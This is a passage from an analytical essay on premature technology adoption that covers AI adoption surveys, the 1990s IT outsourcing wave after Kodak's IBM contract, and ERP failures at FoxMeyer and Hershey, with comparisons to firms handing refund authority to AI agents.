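A manager may tell an interviewer that the firm will invest more in AI, but the firm may not follow through, for example because the budget is gone. *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, the public registration of the Italian experiment, included a plan to ask some firms a year later what they had adopted. Menkhoff followed firms for a year and found that the information made them more likely to adopt AI when the respondent had a lot of say in the firm's decisions. One group had heard about productivity studies and not about other firms, so this is good evidence that information can change behaviour but weaker evidence that firms copy each other.

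Using AI is also very different from giving an agent authority. At the end of 2025, 70% of the firms that Baumann and colleagues studied used AI, but 32% used it very infrequently, 29% moderately and 9% significantly. The ECB, using the same survey, put significant use at 7% across the euro area. A firm can use a free chatbot without investing anything, and the share of firms that had invested in AI by June 2025 was lower than the share using it, averaging 28% and ranging from 20% in Greece to 48% in Austria.

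Estimates elsewhere vary even more. Baumann and colleagues cite a US Census survey in which about 18% of firms used AI, and a survey of firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia in which 69% did. The surveys asked different questions of different firms, which probably explains much of the gap. None of these figures separates firms whose staff occasionally use a chatbot to rewrite an email from firms that let an AI agent issue refunds on its own.

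### Executives who admit to fear of falling behind

In IBM's 2025 CEO study, which surveyed 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. Only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" in adopting technology.

The first answer is useful because executives have little reason to invent a mildly embarrassing weakness. It suggests that many of them recognise the pressure and sometimes give in to it. But "some technologies" could mean a $20,000 chatbot trial, and an executive who doesn't yet understand a technology's value may still have carefully limited what it can access. IBM also sells AI systems and advice on using them, so it benefits when executives worry about being late.

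European firms in the ECB's survey chose their two main reasons for using AI from a list. Improving core processes accounted for 28% of answers, improving other processes for 25%, supporting research and innovation for 14%, reducing staff costs for 12% and widening the range of products for 9%. These five ordinary business reasons make up 88% of the answers, yet firms in the same survey planned to invest more when they heard that their peers had invested. A manager may have started looking for better processes because a competitor did, and could truthfully give either reason.

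Firms can also fear falling behind while underestimating how many competitors use AI. A shop owner may believe that only one competitor in ten has a refund agent and still worry about the one that refunds customers in a minute.

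## The IT outsourcing wave after Kodak's 1989 contract

The experiments on AI investment followed firms for a year at most, which is too short to show how a wave of adoption ends. In an earlier wave, during the 1990s, many large firms handed their computer operations to outside companies, which then acted inside the firms' systems much as an AI agent does. Researchers have argued over whether these firms were copying Eastman Kodak, and they followed many of the contracts long enough to learn their outcomes.

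### Kodak hands over its data centres

In July 1989 Kodak announced that IBM would build, own and run a data centre in Rochester, New York, to replace four of Kodak's own, three in Rochester and one in Colorado. IBM would offer jobs to about 275 Kodak employees according to UPI (1989), or about 300 according to Tech Monitor. The day before, Kodak had announced a $225 million charge for job cuts and restructuring. A Kodak spokesman said that analysts expected savings of up to 40 or 50%, though some of that might go to IBM.

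The Los Angeles Times reported in *IBM to Manage Kodak Data System* that IBM approached Kodak with the outsourcing proposal while it was trying to depend less on hardware and software sales. An IBM vice president told the press that the partnership would become a showcase for the whole industry.

The companies did not disclose the price. The Rochester Business Journal's *Outsourcers eye chance to win Kodak IT contract* (2003) put it at $250 million over ten years, shared between IBM and two other suppliers. The article also quotes researchers at Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), who wrote that Kodak was the first major American company to outsource its information systems without being in serious financial trouble, and that its example soon made outsourcing legitimate. CSC also sold outsourcing, so it had a reason to favor this account.

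*The Value of Selective IT Sourcing* cites estimates that the IT outsourcing market grew from $4 billion a year in 1989 to nearly $40 billion by the mid-1990s. Other estimates for 1995 are almost twice as high, probably because they count different services. Continental Bank, General Dynamics and other large firms transferred staff, buildings and equipment to vendors for seven to ten years. *The Information Systems Outsourcing Bandwagon* (Lacity and Hirschheim, 1993) cites a forecast that every Fortune 500 company would consider outsourcing and that 20% would sign a contract by 1994.

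### A model of copying

Researchers tested for imitation with an equation that describes how fast a practice spreads:

dN/dt = [p + qN(t)][m − N(t)]

Here N(t) is the number of firms that have outsourced by month t, and m is the number that ever might, so m − N(t) firms are still undecided. In any month, each undecided firm has a probability of about p + qN(t) of outsourcing. The constant p represents influence from outside the group, such as vendors' sales calls and the business press. The term qN(t) represents copying and grows with every new adopter.

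For a hypothetical group of 180 potential adopters, the table shows how many would outsource each month under copying alone (q = 0.001), under outside influence alone (p = 0.03), and under both at half strength (p = 0.015 and q = 0.0005).

| Firms that have outsourced so far | Copying alone | Outside influence alone | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 90 | 8.1 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
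| 160 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

With 20 adopters, for example, copying gives each of the 160 undecided firms a 2% chance of outsourcing that month (0.001 × 20), or 3.2 new adopters on average. If firms are influenced only by copying, adoption starts slowly, is fastest when half the firms have adopted, and then slows as fewer undecided firms remain. If they are influenced only by outside sources, adoption is fastest at the start and slows from then on.

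Researchers fit the model to monthly counts of real contracts by finding the values of p, q and m that bring the curve closest to the counts. They do this three times, with q set to zero, with p set to zero, and with both free, and compare how well the curves fit.

### The dispute over the Kodak effect

Loh and Venkatraman (1992), in *Diffusion of information technology outsourcing*, searched electronic databases of publications for American outsourcing contracts and found 60 between April 1988 and August 1990. They compared the periods before and after Kodak's announcement and found that copying fitted the data better than outside influence did, but only in the later period. They called this change the "Kodak effect".

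In *Diffusion of Information Systems Outsourcing*, Hu, Saunders and Gebelt (1997) repeated the test with 175 firms that had outsourced between January 1985 and January 1995. They compared a model of copying alone, a model of outside influence alone, and two models that combined them. The combined models explained the data best. They found no evidence of a Kodak effect, which they noted directly contradicted the earlier study.

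The second study has the better data. Loh and Venkatraman had only about two contracts a month, and their data covered only 13 months after the month of Kodak's announcement, so a few extra deals in the summer of 1990 could have changed the shape of the curve. Their count also depended on what publications chose to report. If journalists found outsourcing more newsworthy after Kodak's announcement, reported contracts would have risen faster than real ones, which would have looked like copying.

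However, the best models in Hu and colleagues' study still include copying, so the results do not show that firms ignored each other. A combined model can also never fit worse than either simpler model, because setting p or q to zero turns it into one of them. Its better fit is evidence in its favor only if the comparison accounts for its extra flexibility.

Neither study could separate copying from the effect of a growing sales campaign. The model assumes that outside influence (p) is constant, but vendors hire more salespeople when a market grows quickly. If p rose from 0.02 when 20 firms had adopted to 0.09 when 90 had, it alone would produce 3.2 and then 8.1 adoptions a month, exactly as copying does in the table. Falling prices could also explain this or any other S-shaped curve.

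The equation is also an odd way to look for the influence of one famous firm, because it gives Kodak the same weight as a small insurer. If every firm had watched only Kodak, the pressure to outsource would have jumped in July 1989 and then stayed level, however many others followed. That jump would appear in the equation as a rise in p, so imitation of Kodak alone would be counted as outside influence.

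Han, Kauffman and colleagues (2011) used a different test for contagion in *Are There Contagion Effects in IT Outsourcing?* They reasoned that if outsourcing spread without contagion, announcements over time would follow a lognormal curve, which rises quickly and tails off slowly. The announcements did not follow this curve, and they concluded that contagion was present and that large, visible firms may have set an example for smaller ones. Their theory concerns contracts worth more than $1 billion, four times the reported value of Kodak's. A recession or a burst of selling could also have caused the departure from the curve.

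Three studies suggest that outsourcing became more attractive to firms as others adopted it, but the evidence doesn't show why. The case that Kodak in particular set off the wave is weak. Firms also had their own reasons to outsource, and some might have done so without Kodak's example. *The Myths and Realities of Information Technology Insourcing* (Hirschheim and Lacity, 2000) summarises research showing that the companies most likely to outsource on a large scale were in financial trouble, or had IT departments that performed badly or had little standing in the firm.

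### Promised and actual savings

Advisers and vendors promised that outsourcing would cut a firm's spending on information systems by 10 to 50%. Lacity and Hirschheim studied 14 Fortune 500 companies that had faced the decision whether to outsource, and described the companies' experiences as "sobering news" for anyone ready to follow other firms into outsourcing.

The research later grew to cover 116 decisions by 76 organisations, mostly American and British. *Global Information Technology Outsourcing* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2000) lists each decision with what the organisation expected and whether it got it. In total outsourcing, at least 80% of the IT budget goes to vendors. In selective outsourcing, the firm hands over particular jobs, such as running a data centre, and keeps the rest. The table covers 115 of the decisions, leaving out an Australian state government's economic development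 deal that fits none of the types.

| Decision | Expectations met | Mixed | Not met | Too early or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total outsourcing | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Selective outsourcing | 43 | 2 | 11 | 8 |
| Keeping work in-house or bringing it back | 13 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Where the result was known, total outsourcing met expectations in 36% of cases and selective outsourcing in 77%. The organisations are not a random sample, and those that outsourced selectively may have picked the easiest jobs, such as running an old mainframe until its replacement was ready. Still, the wide gap suggests that how much a firm outsourced mattered more than whether it outsourced at all.

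Contracts mattered too. Lacity and Willcocks describe seven of the outsourcing contracts simply as loose, and all seven failed to meet expectations. One British retailer outsourced its IT, finance and accounting in 1996 after considering only one bid, and signed before agreeing what level of service it would get. It ended the ten-year contract after two years. But only five of the 15 total-outsourcing deals with detailed contracts and known results met expectations, and several of the other ten contracts had large loopholes.

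Some organizations that got their savings still ended up paying more. The Inland Revenue, Britain's tax authority, saved £22 million a year on the services in its original contract, but expected the whole contract to cost £600 million (60%) more than planned because of new technology and requirements. A mining company's vendor ran the existing systems with fewer staff, then quoted high prices for any new work because the company had nobody else to ask.

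Imitation does not explain the careless contracts well. Five of the seven loose contracts were for total outsourcing, and organisations signed three of those five in 1984, 1987 and 1988, before Kodak's announcement. Companies could therefore accept poor terms without a famous example to follow.

A stronger sign of premature outsourcing is that many firms could have tested the vendors' promised savings at little expense before signing. Hirschheim and Lacity studied 14 companies that had chosen to do their IT work themselves. In six of them, senior managers invited bids from both vendors and the company's own IT staff. One petroleum company's IT managers had tried for years to merge its three data centres, but the business units refused to give up their own. Once vendors threatened to take over, the IT staff put in a bid based on the merger, beat two vendors, and cut costs by 43% without outsourcing.

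A firm could have used such a bid to find out how much of the promised saving depended on the vendor. A firm that signed for ten years because its competitors had, without asking for a bid, would meet the definition of premature adoption if the bid would have changed its mind. But users often complained that service got worse when companies cut IT costs in-house, and in four of the 14 companies the IT managers ran the comparison mainly for political reasons and saved nothing.

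### Narrower contracts and a way back

Most firms that were disappointed with outsourcing continued it, but they outsourced less at a time, for shorter periods and on stricter terms. *The Value of Selective IT Sourcing* found that by the mid-1990s the typical deal covered specific activities and lasted less than five years, though the press was still reporting the huge deals. An American manufacturer in Lacity and Willcocks's collection replaced a loose contract with a detailed one in 1996, after two years of service problems, and stopped thinking of its vendor as a partner.

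Kodak's own outsourcing arrangements also changed. Digital Equipment, a computer maker, had supplied some of Kodak's communications services. In a confidential memo, *Summary of Telstar Agreements*, Doyle and Thorp (1993) set out how Digital would transfer the voice network's equipment and staff to Northern Telecom and reprice its services. Kodak stayed with IBM beyond the original ten years, under a contract running to 2005, but by 2003 it was preparing to invite new bids.

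Selective outsourcing could disappoint too. The Australian federal government followed much of the standard advice when it outsourced its IT infrastructure, yet it abandoned the programme in 2001 after a damning audit. Corbitt, who co-wrote a four-year case study of the programme, found a large gap between the promised benefits and the actual results.

Other organisations took the work back, which researchers call backsourcing. A review by von Bary and Westner (2018), *Information Systems Backsourcing*, dates the trend to 2004, but an American chemicals company had done it in 1988. According to Hirschheim and Lacity, the company had signed a seven-year, fixed-price contract in 1984, after a buyout left it deep in debt. In the first month the vendor charged extra for services that managers had assumed were included. Later it cut staff, charged heavily for new technology, and moved its best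 people to other customers once they had learned the company's business.

The IT manager collected evidence of rising costs and worsening service, and persuaded senior managers to end the contract early. The company then bought a new computer and packaged software, and hired back 40 analyst programmers from the vendor. After that initial expense, its IT budget was lower than the contract's fixed price had been. At a rubber and plastics company that outsourced in 1987, IT costs rose to 4% of sales, then fell to 1% after the company took the work back in 1991.

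Leaving a contract early can be expensive even when the firm is right to leave. A British financial services company signed a four-year contract for its data centres in 1995 and ended it in early 1997 at a cost of £6 million. If 30 months remained, it had to gain more than £200,000 a month from leaving to recover that cost. With six months left, it would have needed £1 million a month and would probably have done better to wait. Short contracts therefore make mistakes cheaper to correct, because the firm can let the contract expire.

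Of the 31 publications that von Bary and Westner reviewed, 19 discuss unmet expectations as a reason for taking work back in-house. Nine discuss a lack of knowledge or staff as an obstacle, and eight discuss dependence on the vendor or the cost of switching. The firms in such studies mostly managed to leave their vendors, so the research may understate how many firms wanted to leave but couldn't.

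The Rochester Business Journal reports a 2003 Gartner survey of 70 organisations that had cancelled a large outsourcing contract. Vendors' failure to meet agreed service levels accounted for 46% of the cancellations, relationship problems for about a quarter, cost overruns for 16% and a lack of innovation for 10%. The share due to missed service levels suggests that tighter contracts did not always improve service, though they gave clients clearer grounds for leaving.

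### JPMorgan Chase and IBM

On 30 December 2002 the bank JPMorgan Chase signed a seven-year, $5 billion contract with IBM. It covered data centres, help desks, desktop computers and networks, and about 4,000 employees and contractors were to move to IBM, according to CRN's *IBM Wins $5 Billion, Seven-Year Outsourcing Deal With JPMorgan Chase*. The bank had first planned to divide the work among several suppliers, but eWeek's *Consolidation Move Sealed $5B IBM Deal* (2003) reports that it decided that summer to use only one.

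JPMorgan seemed to be imitating other banks when it signed its seven-year, $5 billion contract with IBM. Deutsche Bank had signed with IBM earlier in December, and Bank of America had signed a $4.5 billion deal with IBM's competitor EDS. Berkowitz, in *J.P. Morgan, IBM in a $5 b, 7-year contract*, described JPMorgan as "mirroring similar moves by other banks". But the same report quotes an analyst who was pleased that IBM had closed its contracts before the end of the year. Salespeople hurrying to meet annual targets could also produce several deals in December.

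Bank One, another large bank, had signed a $2 billion outsourcing contract with IBM and AT&T in 1998. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, cancelled it in 2002, saying publicly that it had not worked out. JPMorgan could therefore have known about at least one prominent failure before it signed its own contract.

The two banks merged in July 2004, and Dimon became president of the combined company. In September, JPMorgan Chase (2004) announced that it would take back its technology, with the 4,000 workers returning from January 2005. The contract had lasted about 21 months, a quarter of its term. JPMorgan said that the merged bank was now large enough to run its own systems. *Chase Cancels IBM Outsourcing Deal, True To Its President's Form* (McDougall, 2004) reported that observers also saw Dimon's influence in the decision. eWeek's *JPMorgan Reclaims IT* reported that the new head of IT, Austin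 Adams, who also came from Bank One, had taken work back from outsourcers six times at earlier companies.

The economics had changed as well. Bank One had invested more than $500 million in three data centres, which the IBM contract would have partly duplicated. Baseline reports that JPMorgan also stopped paying margins of 15 to 20% on hardware and software bought through IBM. When JPMorgan signed the contract, an analyst quoted in American Banker's *IBM, EDS Deals Show Divergent Strategies* thought the bank might save $1 billion over its term. That is about $140 million a year, or 2% of the merged bank's annual IT budget of more than $7 billion, so a modest change in prices or plans could have eliminated the saving.

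In CIO's *Backsourcing Pain*, current and former employees described low morale, delayed projects and years of managers' time spent moving the work out and back again. JPMorgan denied this, saying the transition was smooth because the same people had simply changed employers. It told Baseline that nearly all of the 4,000 had come back. An analyst McDougall interviewed said the bank also owed IBM cancellation fees.

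The JPMorgan case is better evidence about how firms correct outsourcing decisions than about imitation. New managers with firm opinions and spare data centres reversed the outsourcing in a few months, while other clients put up with their contracts for years. The case does not show that JPMorgan outsourced too early, because the merger that made the contract unnecessary came later, and in 2002 the bank could not have counted on getting Bank One's data centres. It could have known that banks often merge, which was a reason to want a shorter contract or a cheap way out.

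Other banks did not quickly copy JPMorgan's reversal. An analyst quoted in Bank Systems & Technology's *JPMorgan Chase Cancels Outsourcing Deal With IBM* expected them to keep increasing their outsourcing, because few had Bank One's experience of running such systems. General Motors, which had relied heavily on outsourcers, waited until 2012 to announce that it would hire 10,000 IT staff over three to five years, according to SCL's *Is Insourcing the New Outsourcing?*.

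### Outsourcers compared with agents

A firm that outsources its computing and a shop that lets an agent pay refunds both give authority to a party they can't fully observe. Von Bary and Westner explain that a client has limited ways to check a vendor's quality before signing, and can't see or control everything the vendor does afterwards. A shop has one advantage, which is that it can log every action its agent takes, but nobody will read the whole log if the agent pays 10,000 refunds a month.

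In both cases the firm's own skills also decay. The mining company couldn't judge or refuse its vendor's prices for new work because it no longer had anyone who could do the work. A shop that lets all its refund clerks go loses the people who would notice if the agent started accepting a strange new kind of claim, and who could take over if the shop switched the agent off.

This loss may be harder to repair when agents replace the staff. Outsourced staff usually keep doing the same job for the vendor, so JPMorgan could take back thousands of people who knew its systems, and the chemicals company could rehire its 40 analysts. Clerks whom an agent replaces find other work. If the shop keeps two of its ten clerks to check a sample of refunds, they can train new colleagues, but if it keeps none, it has to start again. The shop can withdraw an agent's permission to pay refunds in minutes, though,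 provided it has someone to do the work instead.

The comparison fails on responsibility, because an outsourcer can lose money, its reputation or its contract when it does the job badly, while an agent has nothing to lose. An American services company that had promised its shareholders savings of 20% threatened to sue its vendor when the savings did not appear. IBM had to invest in JPMorgan's systems before earning much from them, and then lost most of a $5 billion contract. A shop that uses an agent may have a claim against the company that sold it, but only as far as their contract and the law allow, and a seller with thousands of customers may hardly notice one shop's loss.

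Being able to sue doesn't fully protect a customer either. The IRS, the US tax authority, spent $285 million on a system to process paper returns before ending the contract. But the threat of a lawsuit or a lost contract gives an outsourcer a reason to prevent failures, while a shop that uses an agent has to guard against them itself.

Clients could also usually see when outsourcing was going wrong. The chemicals company found unexpected charges on its bill in the first month, and its users complained for years before it acted. A shop with a refund agent may get no such warning before a rare, large loss, and may spend the months beforehand giving the agent more authority.

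## The ERP wave of the 1990s

By the mid-1990s, years of job cuts and outsourcing had left many firms with too few programmers to update their own software. Many replaced it with enterprise resource planning (ERP), a single system that runs a firm's orders, stock, accounts and staff records. Many large firms bought ERP at about the same time, which looked like imitation, but they also shared a deadline. A few lost heavily in well-known failures, but researchers have also measured how ERP turned out on average.

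### One system for the whole firm

Before ERP, each department usually had its own software. A kettle maker's sales office might record an order for 500 kettles, and clerks would retype it for the warehouse and again for the accounts department. If the warehouse had only 300 kettles, the sales office might not find out until the customer complained. An ERP system has one central database, and each department works in its own part of the software, called a module. When the sales office enters the order, the system updates the stock, delivery and invoice records.

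Mistakes spread just as quickly. If somebody records a box of 12 kettles as one kettle, the warehouse may ship 12 and the invoice charge for one. Departments can no longer keep their own rules, so they have to agree on when a sale is final and who may change a price. Wang (2009), in *Popular Concepts beyond Organizations*, notes that managers at large companies found they had to change how they worked to match the "best practices" built into the software.

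Gartner introduced the term ERP in April 1990 to describe a successor to the planning software that many large manufacturers disliked. The German company SAP released its main ERP product, R/3, two years later. By the end of 1998, more than 60% of the 1,000 largest US companies had installed the core parts of an ERP system.

### Reasons for the rush

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s had saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, so old software might confuse 2000 with 1900. A firm could correct the code line by line or replace the software.

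Suppose that correcting the code would cost a firm $20 million and bring no other benefit, while ERP would cost $60 million and bring benefits worth $50 million. In an ordinary year, the firm should keep its old software, because it would lose $10 million by buying ERP. As 2000 approached, the firm had to spend at least $20 million whichever option it chose. ERP then cost only $40 million more than correcting the code, and its $50 million in benefits made it the better choice by $10 million. Thousands of firms faced the same deadline, so many would have bought ERP in the same few years even if none of them knew what the others were doing.

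The deadline also made waiting risky. A firm that waited for ERP to improve might have entered 2000 with no working system. If a launch went wrong in the autumn of 1999, the firm could fall back on its old software for only a few months, unless it had also paid to correct that software.

To test how far the year-2000 problem accounted for interest in ERP, Wang counted the articles about ERP in 201 periodicals and found 2,270 published between October 1991 and December 2002. Coverage grew slowly until about 1997, then jumped, and began to fall in 2000. Wang compared each periodical's coverage of ERP with the coverage of various business problems in the previous quarter, after allowing for sales of ERP software and a steady trend over time. Coverage of the year-2000 problem and of ageing software in general predicted coverage of ERP, but coverage of scattered information did not, although this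 was one of the problems that ERP's promoters had originally said it would solve.

The evidence that scattered information didn't matter is weaker than the evidence that the year-2000 deadline did. Wang found only 69 articles about scattered information in 11 years, fewer than two a quarter, which is very little data for a statistical test. The technology boom of the late 1990s might also have increased coverage of both ERP and the year-2000 problem, and controlling for a steady trend would not remove the effect of a sudden surge. Wang counted articles rather than purchases, but gives several reasons to think that publicity encourages purchases.

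Suppliers and consultants had a lot to gain from the deadline. Wang describes ERP in the early 1990s as a solution in search of a problem, and in the year 2000 its sellers found one that every manager could understand. Consultants had also spent years selling business process reengineering, the redesign of a firm's work from scratch. Many firms that tried it found that no software supported their new methods, and ERP could fill that gap. Consultants' fees were large. According to Tech Monitor, the drug wholesaler FoxMeyer paid about $30 million to Andersen Consulting, which installed its SAP system.

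The evidence for imitation is thinner. A good example would be a firm that had already corrected its old software but bought ERP because its competitors had, and such a firm can't be identified from article counts. Wang reports that the market for new ERP systems seemed to be in decline from 2000. The decline fits the deadline better than imitation, since firms copying one another had no reason to stop in January 2000. But sellers may also have been running out of large firms without an ERP system.

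### Firms that grow alike without copying

ERP could make firms more alike whatever their reasons for buying it, because the software contains a template for how a firm should work, and firms that install the same software tend to adopt the same procedures. Benders, Batenburg and van der Blonk (2006), in *Sticking to standards*, called this "technical isomorphism" and added it to the coercive, mimetic and normative pressures that DiMaggio and Powell had described. Benders and colleagues studied a Dutch publisher that wanted to be different from its competitors but still adapted its organisation to its ERP system, under both coercive and technical pressure.

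In *Technical isomorphism at work* (Batenburg, Benders and van der Blonk, 2008), the same researchers followed a Dutch gas transport company to see how this happens. Under a policy the company called "SAP unless", its IT staff first checked whether SAP's software could handle each new task, and they bought or wrote something else only if it could not. Where the software didn't fit the way the company worked, the company was normally supposed to adapt to the software.

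SAP discouraged companies from departing from this policy. It supplied blueprints drawn from earlier projects, with each employee's role and permissions already defined. It gave discounts to customers that set up an approved centre of SAP experts, but a centre that asked for too many modifications could lose its approval. Customers that modified the software without telling SAP got no help with the resulting problems. Batenburg and colleagues compare the result to a corridor, in which each decision to conform leaves fewer options for the next.

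The gas company had also helped SAP write its standard software for utilities, and it worked with five other European gas companies to improve that software. A utility that later bought the software would come to resemble the gas company without ever having looked at how that company worked. The purchase might be an act of imitation, but the resemblance would not be evidence of imitation.

The case rests on a few interviews at one company, which was unusually keen to conform. Using the same software also doesn't guarantee that companies behave the same way. Batenburg and colleagues cite research by Le Loarne on the purchasing department of Pechiney, a French metals group, where employees got around SAP's controls by logging in as one another, and even as their bosses. Pechiney formally had the same approval steps as other SAP customers, but some purchases did not really go through them.

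### FoxMeyer

FoxMeyer was the fourth-largest drug wholesaler in the United States, with sales of about $5.5 billion a year. It began a $65 million project to replace its mainframe software with R/3. Its head of IT told *Computerworld* in 1994, "We are betting our company on this." *Are you gambling on a magic bullet?* (Markus and Benjamin, 1997) quotes the remark as an example of unrealistic faith in technology.

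While FoxMeyer was installing R/3, it also built a highly automated warehouse, whose separate software had to exchange information with R/3. Then it won a big contract with a group of hospitals and brought the launch forward by 90 days. The project team tested only the parts of R/3 that it had set up, not how they affected the rest of the system. An earlier check that R/3 could handle the number of orders had used too little data. By one account, R/3 handled 10,000 transactions a day at FoxMeyer, compared with 420,000 on the old mainframes.

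The warehouse opened in July 1995. FoxMeyer's competitor McKesson later bought the business, and McKesson's *Form 8-K/A* (1997) includes FoxMeyer's accounts. According to these accounts, FoxMeyer shipped more goods to some customers than it billed them for, gave others too much credit, and lost track of some shipments. It discovered the size of the problem only after its financial year ended in March 1996, at least eight months after the launch, and still could not work out how much it had lost in each quarter.

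In August 1996 FoxMeyer filed for bankruptcy. Newspapers and lawyers have often blamed the software, but the accounts contain several larger sums.

| When | What happened | Amount | Connection with the new systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to March 1996 | Correction to the stock records | $18.5 million | The main cause |
| Year to March 1996 | Larger allowance for unpaid bills | $15.5 million | Part of the cause |
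| June 1996 | Assets paid out to the parent company | $94.7 million | None given |
| July and August 1996 | Credit withdrawn by drug makers | About $100 million | Not stated |

The first two sums add up to $34 million, which many accounts give as the cost of the software failure. Without those two sums, FoxMeyer would still have lost about $47 million before tax on its continuing business that year. It also recorded $47 million of unusual costs, mostly for closing warehouses and a data centre, dismissing staff, and contracts it expected to lose money on. Some of these costs came from the same modernisation plan, so the full cost of the project was probably higher than $34 million.

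FoxMeyer's managers blamed the bankruptcy on the drug makers, which cut the company's credit or demanded payment in advance. The Los Angeles Times, in *McKesson to Buy FoxMeyer in Deal Worth $400 Million*, also mentions the collapse of a plan to sell the business to an investor. The drug makers may have lost confidence because of losses the new systems had caused, in which case the software contributed indirectly to the bankruptcy. They may equally have worried because the company had just lost money and handed a large block of assets to its parent.

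The lawsuits don't settle the question. By McKesson's account, FoxMeyer's parent sued McKesson and twelve drug makers in January 1997, alleging fraud, unfair competition and conspiracy. FoxMeyer's bankruptcy trustee sued Andersen Consulting for $500 million in 1998. Soon afterwards the trustee sued SAP for the same amount, as The Register reported in *SAP software "hastened" company's demise* (1998). The trustee also tried to cancel debts and claims on property that FoxMeyer had granted to its lenders, according to McCullough's *Memorandum Opinion* in the bankruptcy court. The trustee had a strong reason to sue everyone who might be able to pay, because a trustee's job is to recover money for the creditors, and by March 1997 FoxMeyer had only $17 million of assets to cover $424 million of unsecured debts.

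Nothing in this record suggests that FoxMeyer was copying other firms. It started soon after R/3 came out and hoped to gain an advantage over its competitors. Its deadline came from a customer's contract and had nothing to do with the year 2000. But the launch still looks premature, because FoxMeyer could have tested the whole system at full volume before relying on it. Its gross profit was about four cents on each dollar of sales, so it had little room for billing mistakes.

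### Hershey

The chocolate maker Hershey spent $115 million on a new system to replace scores of old ones, according to the magazine *CFO*. The project ran three months late, and Hershey switched on the remaining parts everywhere at once in July 1999. An on-time launch would have come in about April, a much better month than July, when sales of sweets for Halloween and Christmas were about to begin. Hershey had told investors in its *Consolidated Financial Statements and Management's Discussion and Analysis* for 1998 that its seasonal sales typically peaked in the second half of the year.

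On 13 September Hershey warned that its profits would be lower than expected. In the press release attached to its *Form 8-K* (1999), Hershey's chief executive said that orders remained strong but the company could not fill them all on time. Hershey expected earnings for the year to be 8 to 10% below its forecast of $2.40 a share, a shortfall of roughly $27 million to $34 million. Hershey had chocolate to ship, and its inventories grew by $146 million in the first nine months of 1999, compared with $67 million in the same months of 1998. Meanwhile, retailers bought Halloween sweets from Mars and Nestlé.

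Hershey clearly lost sales because of the July launch, but the 12% fall that writers on ERP often quote doesn't measure how much. Third-quarter sales fell from $1,217 million to $1,067 million, and Hershey's *Form 10-Q* (1999) attributes part of this to the sale of its pasta business in January. It also shows that sales in the first half of the year, before the launch, were already 9% lower than a year earlier. Hershey's *Proxy Statement and 1999 Annual Report to Stockholders* (2000) explains that retailers had too much stock at the time, so sales might have improved in the second half without the launch. Baseline put the lost sales at about $150 million for the whole year.

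Outsiders disagree about the main mistake. Many have criticised Hershey for launching everything together. A writer in Manufacturing Automation argues that the project would have failed however Hershey launched it, because the company had taken shortcuts in testing, training or moving its data. That is a guess, since Hershey refused Baseline's repeated requests to discuss what went wrong. Hershey did say that its distribution centres were short of capacity, which would have made any delay harder to recover from.

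There is no direct evidence of imitation here either. By 1999 most large companies had ERP, so Hershey may have felt behind, but it also had scores of old systems and less than six months until 2000. The deadline could explain why it launched in July instead of waiting for the quiet months after Christmas. Whether the launch was premature depends on how many of the old systems would have worked in January, which outsiders can't know.

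Hershey kept the software. The company reported that it fixed the remaining faults early in 2000 and got through its next busy season without trouble. Its share price rose 35.7% that year. According to Baseline, Hershey later upgraded the system on schedule and under budget.

### Launching all at once or in steps

Suppose a firm with ten warehouses thinks there is a 20% chance that its new system has a serious fault, and that the fault would cost $5 million at each warehouse using the system. If the firm launches everywhere at once, its expected loss is $10 million (0.2 × 10 × 5). If it starts with one warehouse and fixes the fault before going further, its expected loss is $1 million. Starting with one warehouse is better as long as running the old and new systems side by side costs less than $9 million.

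Dow Corning, a maker of silicone products, installed R/3 at about the same time as FoxMeyer, starting with three pilot sites in Britain. When the pilots fell behind schedule, it reduced what the system would do and kept the testing. It finished installing the system worldwide in December 1998, on time and within budget, although it had used no consultants and had trained its staff poorly.

Some firms launched their whole ERP system at once, knowing the risks. Brown and Vessey, in *NIBCO's "Big Bang"*, describe a company whose project leaders warned its executives that productivity and profits would fall at first. A firm that expects a fall can build up stock, choose a quiet month and tell its customers. Launching in steps has drawbacks too, because an ERP system is meant to connect departments, and one that covers only some of them needs temporary links to the old software.

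A small start also reveals only the faults that appear on a small scale. If R/3 could really handle just 10,000 transactions a day at FoxMeyer, a pilot at one quiet warehouse might have gone perfectly, and only a test at full volume would have revealed the limit. We therefore can't conclude from the two famous failures that launching all at once was the main cause, since both companies may also have tested too little. Launching in steps does reliably limit how much a firm loses from a fault that its tests missed.

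### The average firm

Studies of more typical firms are less alarming. McAfee measured how well a computer factory filled its orders before and after it installed ERP. Within four months of the launch, the factory was performing significantly better than before, according to a summary in *Enterprise resource planning* (2003). *The Impact of Enterprise Information Technology Adoption on Operational Performance* (2002), the final version of McAfee's study, describes a dip immediately after the launch, followed by a recovery as the staff learned to use the system. A four-month dip at Hershey would have lasted from July to the end of October, almost exactly its busiest season.

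In *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (2002), Hitt, Wu and Zhou compared the accounts of many firms that had bought SAP's software with those of firms that had not. The buyers performed better on a range of financial measures, although their productivity and business performance slowed temporarily soon after installation. Investors also valued them more highly relative to their assets. But well-run firms may have been more likely to buy ERP in the first place, and investors may have admired the purchase itself, much as *Fortune*'s survey respondents admired firms with fashionable quality programmes. The study also had little long-term data.

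Hendricks, Singhal and Stratman studied 186 firms' announcements of ERP projects in *The impact of enterprise systems on corporate performance* (2007). They found some evidence that profitability improved, but no improvement in share returns. Investors may have expected the benefits to roughly equal the costs, or may have known about the projects before the announcements. Despite the publicity about failures, Hendricks and colleagues found no persistent evidence that ERP made firms perform worse.

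Profitability improved more for early adopters. This is probably the best hint in the ERP research that later firms bought the system for weaker reasons, as the imitation argument predicts. But late adopters may also have gained less because they were hurrying to finish before 2000, or because their competitors already had the same system.

Average results can be good even when some projects fail terribly. If 97 firms out of 100 each gain $10 million from ERP and the other three each lose $200 million, the average gain is still $3.7 million. Newspapers will write about the three failures, while a study of averages will find a modest benefit, or a larger one if bankrupt firms are missing from its data. Hershey could not have used the average to decide whether to launch in July.

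### From ERP to agents

A firm that gives work to AI agents should probably expect a difficult start too, since its staff have to learn what the agents can do and reorganise their own work. But ERP's troubles tended to come early, while staff were still learning the system, whereas the largest loss from an agent may come long after staff have got used to it.

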